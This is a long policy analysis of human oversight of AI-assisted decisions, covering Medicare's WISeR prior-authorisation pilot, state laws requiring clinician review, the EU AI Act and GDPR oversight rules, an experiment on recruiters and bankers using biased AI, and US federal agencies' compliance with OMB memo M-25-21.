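On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, brought AI-assisted prior authorisation into traditional Medicare. Its six-year trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers six states, with one technology company reviewing requests in each. The services include steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS had reason for concern about some of these, as average spending on skin substitutes rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

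The agency pays the companies a percentage of the savings from claims they deny, and says it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, as HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026) reports. A company therefore earns more by refusing more, up to the point where the penalties bite. Appeals are a weak trigger for those penalties. In 2022, KFF found, patients and providers appealed only 6.4% of prior authorisation denials in traditional Medicare, so CMS would have to look for wrong refusals itself among the cases that nobody contests. (Medicare Advantage insurers have a simpler incentive, since they generally keep what they do not spend on care. The Medicare Rights Center notes a federal finding that for-profit plans were likelier than non-profit ones to refuse nursing-facility care.)

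Under WISeR's rules, only an appropriately licensed clinician may recommend that Medicare refuse payment. Cohere Health, the company for Texas, goes further, claiming that its technology is "never used to deny care", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. But if software approves the straightforward requests and passes on the rest, the clinician knows that the software did not approve any of the cases they review. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* raise two concerns that a licensing requirement does not address: that clinicians with heavy workloads will often defer to the AI, and that the companies' proprietary tools prevent providers from seeing how the AI assessed a claim.

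Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first results in October, in a research letter that HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises. They compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first half of 2026, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The drop is good evidence that WISeR changed behaviour, but not that its decisions were right, because use would also fall if doctors gave up requesting approval.

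CMS has shown it can intervene. In the first three months, it sent requests for information or for corrective action plans to at least four of the six companies, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing. It later demanded a corrective plan from Virtix Health, the company for Washington state, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. These interventions reportedly concerned late responses, technical failures and poor communication. Such problems are easy to measure, and an agency can strictly enforce standards for them without learning whether any refusal was correct.

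The programme's legal authority is also in question. Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* reports that in May the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. Lawmakers would then have had a chance to block it. Some have since introduced resolutions to repeal it.

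### Why appeals cannot give the error rate

Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of those, KFF reports. The reversal rate is higher still for admission to nursing facilities. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. Of the refusals, 18% were appealed, and insurers reversed 95% of those, or 97% where naviHealth had made the decision.

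A reversal rate covers only the refusals that somebody appealed, so a rate above 80% does not show that more than 80% of all refusals are wrong. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth makes a similar inference when it claims that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, and social media posts have repeated the claim. As an example, an insurer might refuse 1,000 requests, and patients might appeal 100 of the refusals and win 80. The example assumes for now that every appeal reaches the right answer.

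| | Number | Fewest that could be wrong | Most that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Appealed and upheld | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Never appealed | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 980 (98%) |

The share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. That range includes the 80% reversal rate, but it is too wide to show that the error rate is close to 80%. The complaint's own figures widen the range, because it alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The error rate could then be anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%.

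The 900 may not resemble the 100. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the reversal rate overstates how often denials are wrong. But a frail patient with no family to help may not appeal, and so go without care that was plainly due. Appeals may not always be right either. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the appeal supplied, so the first reviewer may have been right to refuse on the evidence available.

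A better method is to have independent doctors check a random sample of refusals. If they checked 100 of the 900 and found 30 wrong, the best estimate would be 270 wrong refusals among the 900, and 350, or 35%, of all refusals. The margin of error would be about eight percentage points. The inspector general used this method in a 2022 report on refusals from June 2019, and found that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure predates much of the software now in use, but it shows how much an error rate can differ from a reversal rate.

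High reversal rates still matter. Insurers decide the first round of these appeals themselves, so a 95% rate means they almost always reversed their own denials when asked to reconsider. The rate for rehabilitation hospitals was only 43%, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, and ranged from 14% to 86% between insurers. A regulator can use differences that large to decide where to sample first.

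### State laws that require a clinician's decision

The cases against UnitedHealth and Cigna depend heavily on promises in insurance documents, which an insurer could rewrite, whereas a statute is harder to avoid. Under California's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician or other health professional who is competent in the clinical issues involved may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California was considering a claim under that provision.

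States have since written laws with AI in mind. A California law in force since 2025 requires the clinician to consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and bars AI tools from basing a determination solely on group data. In 2025, Texas barred automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgment.

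These laws address some of the causes. A doctor who signs refusals in batches is hardly reviewing them individually, and one who never opens the file can't consider the patient's history. But none of the three laws sets a minimum time for a review. A target for how often doctors agree with the tool seems incompatible with independent judgment, but a patient would have to know about the target to challenge it, and patients suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to get the records. California lets its regulator inspect the tools, but that doesn't give the reviewing doctor an explanation of any particular result.

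State rules also do not apply to some health plans. Federal law overrides most of these rules for Medicare Advantage plans, where insurers have used nH Predict, and state insurance law generally does not cover employers that fund their own health plans.

Texas's ban looks the strictest, but its reach depends on what counts as software "partly" making a decision. If a tool predicts that a patient will need 17 days of care and a doctor then ends coverage on day 17, UnitedHealth would argue that the doctor decided. A regulator could achieve more by requiring insurers to report how long each review took and how often reviewers departed from the tool's prediction, and by having outside doctors check a random sample of denials.

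## The European Union's human oversight rule and the experiments that test it

The European Union's AI Act has a single set of rules on human oversight for hiring, lending, welfare, policing, migration, the courts and several other fields. Article 14 requires companies that build AI systems to make oversight possible. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to appoint people to oversee them, and Article 27 requires some of these organisations to first assess how the system could affect people's rights.

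These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them about a week beforehand, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Evidence on whether human reviewers can do what the Act expects of them is limited, and much of it is discouraging.

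### What the AI Act requires

The Act calls the company that develops an AI system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. If an employer buys a CV-screening tool, the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission expected to make up 5–15% of AI systems on the market.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that an overseer be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it or decline to use it, and bring it to a safe halt. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, two competent people must separately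 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this for police and border authorities. Otherwise, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, so monitoring with a power to intervene can be enough.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it has helped make decisions about them. "Support" presumably includes enough time, but the Act sets no minimum.

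Article 27 applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Before they first use a high-risk system, they must describe whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then send the results to a regulator. The amended text, in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, lets them reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. These organizations do not have to show that their overseers catch mistakes.

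Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first named in any EU law. They argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, and it can put a warning on the screen. But the bias arises in the deployer's office, partly because of how the deployer organises the work, and the provider can't reduce the workload there.

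The duty would also be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer deferred too readily, a regulator would need to know the right decision, and in hiring or asylum cases there may be no agreed answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now in preparation should refer to current research on how people work with AI. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring only awareness of it.

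### The GDPR and decisions that a person merely adopts

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. An organisation might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software produces.

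The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a version of this problem in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay a loan and sent the scores to banks, which then decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. A low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

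The court worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the law. The agency could then escape Article 22 because its score was merely preparation, according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected.

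SCHUFA matters for human review because the court considered how far the score determined the outcome. The same reasoning might apply to a benefits officer who adopts nearly every recommendation from the office's own software. But the case involved two separate companies, and the court's phrase "draws strongly" is not a precise threshold. Agreement rates can't be used to set one, just as they couldn't show whether the Spanish police relied too much on their risk scores. If regulators treated high agreement as proof of rubber-stamping, officers would have a reason to override some recommendations just to appear independent, and many of those overrides would be wrong.

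The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in the same package as the AI Omnibus. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed the package, says the changes would have weakened Article 22 but that a draft compromise between governments dropped them. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus became law.

### Can a rule on oversight make matters worse?

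The AI Act relies on human oversight to reduce the harm that AI systems do. Ben Green criticized this approach in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argued that such policies let an agency use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it. If people can't reliably correct the algorithm, this condition protects nobody, but it still makes the algorithm look acceptable. The agency may then adopt a flawed system that it could not otherwise have defended.

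Green would instead put the burden on the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence about how the algorithm and its oversight perform. The proposal would then go through democratic review.

Other researchers think oversight can work if institutions design it properly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that bad oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They propose assigning the work deliberately and judging it by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer might watch for falling accuracy across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might have the power to order retraining.

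Gaube and colleagues describe three standards for success, each harder than the last. The lowest requires that people can take over when the AI fails. The next requires them to detect its errors and decide whether to override it. The highest is synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in discussing synergy and as evidence that overseers can miss wrong outputs or fail to correct them. Because the meta-analysis dates from 2024, it covers older systems than institutions are now buying.

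These positions are closer than they seem, because whether people can correct an algorithm is an empirical question. An office that tested its reviewers and found them good at correcting the algorithm would have answered much of Green's objection. His point about timing is harder to answer. Under Article 27, an agency describes its oversight, notifies the regulator and goes ahead, without having to collect any evidence first. But an agency that has to wait for proof will keep relying on human decisions in the meantime, and those have their own errors and biases.

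### An experiment with recruiters and lenders

Few experiments compare decisions by people alone with decisions by people using AI. Kaya and Bogers (2026) call such comparisons of fairness in hiring "scarce". One of the largest comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

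The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, which stood in for doing a job. Each also received a small stake that tripled in value and chose how much to return, which stood in for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality among its inputs, and the "fair" one did not.

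In summer 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. Both AIs showed an overall grade for each applicant and how much each characteristic had contributed to it. Participants earned money according to how well one of the applicants they had chosen performed.

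Participants gave the advice little weight. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time.

The advice still changed who was chosen. Participants without AI favoured women and Germans. Participants with the fair AI still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. Those with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women and Italians. A low agreement rate therefore does not prove that a reviewer's judgement is independent, because a reviewer can reject much of a system's advice and still be influenced by its bias.

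Participants with the generic AI knew about its bias because the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The experiment is therefore relevant to the AI Act's aim of protecting overseers through awareness, although the warning concerned discrimination, not automation bias. No group used the generic AI without a warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning helped a little or not at all.

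The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded in its summary of the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The Lab is part of the European Commission, which had itself proposed human oversight as a safeguard.

### Deference, aversion and selective adherence

Researchers disagree about what overseers typically do wrong. Those who study automation bias find that people defer too much to automated advice. Others find algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgment. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their results mainly as algorithm aversion.

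Selective adherence means that people follow advice only when it fits what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc discussed it alongside automation bias in a 2023 article on decisions in the public sector. Gaudeul and colleagues list this article among studies of selective reliance on AI. They also list a study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, which found that front-line officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment.

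Selective adherence would be especially bad for oversight because reviewers would overturn a fair system's decisions when those decisions conflicted with their prejudices. Reviewers who always deferred would at least leave the fair decisions unchanged.

The Joint Research Centre's data give only weak support for the idea that people give extra weight to AI advice they like. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But a recruiter who prefers men will often agree with an AI that prefers men even if the recruiter ignores it. If participants had given extra weight to advice they liked, their own preferences should have predicted their choices more strongly when they had the generic AI, but this did not happen. Personal preference and the AI's grade seem to have affected choices separately.

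Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. People may well defer to a machine on a calculation but distrust it on a person's character. In follow-up interviews, the recruiters and bankers similarly said they were happy for AI to analyse data, less happy for it to guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge soft qualities such as those that come out in an interview.

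Laboratory tasks leave out much of what determines whether review works in an office. The work at stake was five minutes of adding up numbers, and a participant who chose badly lost a few euros. Participants had no files to read or former employers to call, so even a conscientious one had nothing further to check. The researchers also displayed the AI's bias on the screen, whereas a real overseer might never learn of it. Twelve choices can't show how overseers would behave after six months of such decisions, or after a manager had complained about their overrides.

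### When a reviewer adds as many errors as they remove

Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions with AI and 500 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 40% of the wrong ones, which removes 200 errors. The reviewer also reverses 2% of the 9,500 right decisions, which adds 190 errors. That leaves 490 errors, ten fewer than before. At five minutes a case, the review takes about 833 hours, or 83 hours per net error removed.

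The outcome depends on how often the AI is wrong, as the next table shows for the same reviewer.

| | AI wrong in 20% of cases | AI wrong in 5% | AI wrong in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 2,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Errors caught (40%) | 800 | 200 | 40 |
| Right decisions reversed (2%) | 160 | 190 | 198 |
| Errors after review | 1,360 | 490 | 258 |

With a poor system the reviewer removes almost a third of the errors. With a very good one, the same reviewer more than doubles them. If *e* is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches and *r* the share of right decisions that the reviewer reverses, then review reduces errors only when

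*c* × *e* > *r* × (1 − *e*)

Review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. In the office with 500 errors, 200 of the 390 overrides are right, or 51%. If the reviewer reversed 2.2% of the correct decisions instead of 2%, review would add more errors than it removed.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way whatever the AI's accuracy. People might override a very good system less often, which would reduce both the errors they correct and the errors they introduce. The calculation also assumes that every error matters equally. If the office reviews only refusals, and wrongly refusing someone does five times as much harm as wrongly approving them, the 200 corrected refusals count as 1,000 and the 190 mistaken approvals as 190. The review then prevents far more harm than it causes, which is a good reason to require human sign-off for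 refusals alone, as the US states do with insurers' clinicians.

People may disagree about what counts as an error. Most participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made a mistake whenever they departed from the AI if the standard is earnings, but following the generic AI was the mistake if the standard is equal treatment. An office has to choose its standard before it can tell whether its reviewers are helping.

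### What makes review work

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues that sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize when to intervene, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. Each condition can be tied to the reviewer's two rates, the share of errors caught and the share of correct decisions reversed.

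Time mostly affects the first. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. These were design workshops and didn't test accuracy, but the arithmetic supports the participants' preference. If the office with 500 errors could pick out 2,000 risky decisions that contained 300 of them, its reviewer would catch 120 and wrongly reverse 34 of the 1,700 correct decisions. That would leave 414 errors, for a fifth of the work. If the reviewer spent the time saved on longer reviews and then caught 60% of the 300 errors, 354 would remain. But nobody would review the decisions containing the other 200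 errors, and the system may not mark a decision as risky if it is wrong with high confidence.

A reviewer who knows the work will catch more errors and overturn fewer correct decisions. That competence can fade when people stop doing the task themselves, as accountants, doctors and pilots have found.

Information helps most when it comes from somewhere other than the AI. The recruiters and bankers could see how every characteristic had affected the grade, yet they earned no more than colleagues who worked alone. The explanation showed how the AI had reached the grade but added no information about the applicant. The participants thought they could contribute by judging an applicant's particular situation, which is plausible, but they could not do this from a table of six characteristics. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether decisions had turned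 out to be correct, without which reviewers cannot learn which of their instincts are reliable.

Reviewers reduce errors only if they can correct the ones they notice. For example, a reviewer who spots 60% of the wrong decisions but feels able to reverse only two-thirds of those corrects just 40%. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers authority, but the professionals interviewed after the experiment saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. An organisation that wants its staff to override the AI's decisions when necessary therefore has to tell them so.

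An office has to measure these rates to know any of them. It can find mistaken reversals by having a second expert re-examine the 390 overrides. Missed errors are harder to find because the 300 that remain are scattered among the 9,610 decisions the reviewer approved. An expert who re-examined 500 of those decisions, chosen at random, would find only about 16 errors.

The office can instead plant cases it knows to be wrong in the ordinary queue, count how many the reviewers catch, and withdraw the rest before they affect anyone. With 200 planted errors, it could estimate a 40% detection rate to within about seven percentage points. It could repeat the test after shortening the queue or changing the screen to see whether detection improved. Planted errors only test for the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant, so the office would still need to re-examine some approved decisions at random.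 The planted cases would also have to be realistic, because reviewers who learn to recognise the fakes will score well without reviewing real cases any better.

The AI Act does not require such a test, but a deployer could run one before December 2027 and include the result when it describes its oversight under Article 27. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes Johannes Walter, an economic researcher, on people who treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it. A detection rate of 40% would give these people reason to worry about the AI again.

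## US federal agencies and what their auditors found

US federal agencies already have duties similar to those the European Union has postponed until December 2027. In April 2025 the White House gave them a year to add safeguards to AI that influences serious decisions about people, or stop using it. Auditors have since found that agencies are missing a lot of documentation and have too few staff, but they have found much less evidence about whether the AI makes wrong decisions.

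### What M-25-21 requires

The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, replaced a Biden-era memorandum, M-24-10. Much of it is meant to speed up agencies' adoption of AI. The strictest rules apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, access to housing or credit, and health. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees it.

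OMB lists 15 kinds of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for an agency's actions. They include medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, asylum risk assessment and benefit fraud detection. An official who thinks a particular tool doesn't meet the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

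1. Test the system before using it, in a way that reflects the results expected in real use.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on people's rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the system for declining performance and unexpected effects.
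4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal.
7. Let users and the public comment on the system, and use what they say.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. The EU's AI Act requires an organisation to suspend a system it has reason to think presents a risk, whereas M-25-21 requires an agency to stop a non-compliant use even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.

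Small, temporary pilots are exempt, and a chief AI officer can waive a required practice if following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is easier to claim for agencies that depend more on AI. An agency that has lost the staff to do the work by hand can argue that pausing an untested system would be unacceptable, and it may well be right. An agency that could return to manual work for a month would have little basis for that argument. The chief AI officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

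M-25-21 does not cover national security systems or software that only follows rules written by people. It therefore would not have covered Australia's Robodebt software.

### How agencies read "principal basis"

*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study from Brookings, a Washington think tank, says that in 2024 agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and that they must now flag AI that is the principal basis for one. The change was smaller than the study suggests. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, notes that the 2024 memo, M-24-10, already used "a principal basis" to define AI that affects rights. The looser phrase appeared in M-24-10's lists of uses that agencies had to presume were risky, and M-25-21, the memo that replaced it, applies the stricter test to those uses too.

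If a benefits officer considers a fraud score, a bank statement and a letter from the claimant before stopping a payment, the score has influenced the decision, but it is arguable whether it was a principal basis. The agency that wants to use the score makes that judgment. The wording allows a decision to have more than one principal basis, but agencies interpret it differently. According to Brookings, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) classed tools as not high-impact whenever their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the same department, classed such tools as high-impact while noting that their output was not the sole basis. Two Justice Department offices gave different classifications to what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend.

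Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year, and Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept that status and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Agencies justified more than half of these downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. They also flagged eight uses as risky in 2025 that they had not flagged in 2024.

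An AI tool can do harm even when it isn't the main reason for a decision. In the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers, participants rejected much of the AI's advice, but its bias still changed whom they chose.

### What the inventories reveal

In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, up from 710 in 2023, although clearer reporting instructions probably explain some of the increase. Five agencies reported over half of the uses. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, and Brookings found that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

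Brookings treated a safeguard as missing if the agency listed it as "in process", which seems fair for a system that is already running. But the inventories cover 2025, and agencies had until April 2026 to document their safeguards, so Brookings's figure is better evidence of how much work remained than of how many agencies broke the rule. The inventories also give equal weight to a tool that helps a dozen analysts and one that screens millions of tax returns.

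### Hiring and contractors

Agencies need people to test and monitor their AI systems, but few federal jobs call for AI skills. Brookings collected more than 56,000 advertisements for technical jobs posted since 2016, and just over 1,600 mentioned AI. The annual number rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, during a hiring drive under President Biden. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Many recent recruits were probably still on probation, and so easier to dismiss, when the Trump administration began cutting the workforce in early 2025, but nobody seems to know how many left.

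Contractors do much of the work of developing agencies' AI systems. Most inventory entries don't say who developed the system. Among the roughly 1,600 that do, contractors were involved in 63% of all systems and 72% of those in full use. Brookings suggests the higher share for systems in full use may be because agencies are building more of their newer systems themselves, or because they can build a prototype but need a contractor to put it into service.

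Under M-25-21, an agency that cannot see a contractor's code or data can still test the system by querying it and observing the outputs, or by giving the contractor test data and receiving the results. In the second case the contractor tests its own product, so the agency needs someone who can tell whether the results are credible.

Federal officials struggled to find data scientists to evaluate contractors' proposals and found AI costs hard to understand, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. GAO examined 13 purchases in depth at the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of government. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, because their policies "did not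 require them to", according to GAO, as quoted by FedScoop. All four agreed to change this.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would partly make up for staff cuts at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). But GAO found that the cuts had also removed people who worked on AI, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*. The IRS's research unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI full or part time. Another team lost half its staff and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects.

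One official told GAO that the IRS might shelve a model that flags tax returns for audit because it might not have enough staff to do the audits. Others warned that fewer audits would produce less data for training future models. The IRS still planned to use more AI but had not worked out what skills it would need.

### Audits of the IRS, Agriculture and Defense

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reported in September 2026 on five high-impact AI tools that the IRS already uses to help choose which cases to work on. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments written under guidance older than M-25-21, according to ExecutiveGov. Four of the five had no records of data testing.

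Staff told TIGTA that they had checked the data and judged it fit for use. Managers "did not prioritize" documenting or standardising those checks, according to the report as quoted in FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. All five tools drew on the same data warehouse, whose web page advises against using it in place of the original systems for operational decisions. The IRS had 225 AI uses in its inventory in December 2025, so a sample of five tools that share one warehouse can't show how common these gaps are across the agency.

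TIGTA recommended better assessments and standard data checks. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline, and apparently kept the tools running in the meantime. The duty to stop using the tools has little force if neither the agency nor its auditor invokes it.

In May, the Agriculture Department's inspector general found that the department had not fully put the required security and governance controls for AI in place (USDA OIG, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, 2026). Jamison (2026), in *OIG Finds Cybersecurity, Governance Gaps in USDA AI Systems*, reports that 73 of the 82 AI uses identified had no authorisation to operate, the security approval that a federal system needs before it runs. The department had also missed OMB's deadlines for updating its policies and setting minimum safeguards. It had no policy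 on generative AI and had prioritised using the technology over controlling it, according to Government Executive's *USDA is using AI, but doesn't have the required controls* (2026). The department accepted all four of the inspector general's recommendations.

Not all of the 73 uses are dangerous. For example, the department uses AI to estimate corn and soybean yields, where a mistake would not directly cause anyone to lose a benefit. A security approval also tests something different from M-25-21's practices, since a system that is safe from hackers can still give bad advice.

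GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October, focuses on how the Defense Department organises its oversight of AI. The department reported 378 AI uses in February 2026. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the adoption of AI and oversees the Responsible AI programme, which is meant to keep the technology safe, lawful and trustworthy. GAO found that the office had problems with staffing and coordination across the department. It recommended that the office define who does what in the forum that handles Responsible AI issues, and how often the forum meets.

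The department set out 64 lines of work for the programme in 2022, but these basic matters were still unsettled four years later. The office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it down the hierarchy to sit under the official in charge of research and engineering. A new strategy in January 2026 called for an "AI first" force and faster development.

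### Missing paperwork and demonstrated harm

None of these audit findings establishes that an AI system wronged anyone. A missing impact assessment may mean that nobody considered the risks, or that somebody did but didn't record it. TIGTA's warning that poor documentation "may result in" inaccurate or biased outputs is a prediction, and it is less alarming if the IRS staff's account of their checks is accurate.

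*IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reports that IRS chatbots gave incorrect answers that could lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns. TIGTA also examined the automated matching that the IRS used when ICE requested the addresses of more than 1.2 million people. The IRS supplied about 47,000. Inconsistent formatting in ICE's data led to questionable matches, and the process labelled some incomplete or inaccurate addresses as valid, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*. A wrong address could send immigration officers to the wrong home, though faulty matches do not prove that this happened. The matching may not have used AI, and if it only followed fixed rules, M-25-21 would not apply to it.

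Without records, a mistake is hard to trace. If a taxpayer asks why the IRS chose their return for audit and the agency has no record of how it tested the data, it may be unable to say whether bad data was to blame. But even complete records would not show that the tool works. M-25-21 lets an agency support the expected benefits in its impact assessment with "qualitative analysis", so an assessment can meet that requirement without giving an error rate.

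The IRS could use its audit results to measure how well a model selects returns. Suppose 300 of 1,000 audits of returns selected by the model end with no change to the tax owed, compared with 700 of 1,000 audits of returns chosen at random. The model would be selecting much better than chance, but 300 people would still have gone through an audit that changed nothing. Auditors reviewing the IRS would learn more about the model from these two numbers than from checking whether its forms were complete.

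### The official who called human review "untenable"

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. He said AI tools would have to "do the work, and then report back to us". Ajay Phogat, an adviser to CBP's chief information officer, supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, which leaves the giver responsible for what follows (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

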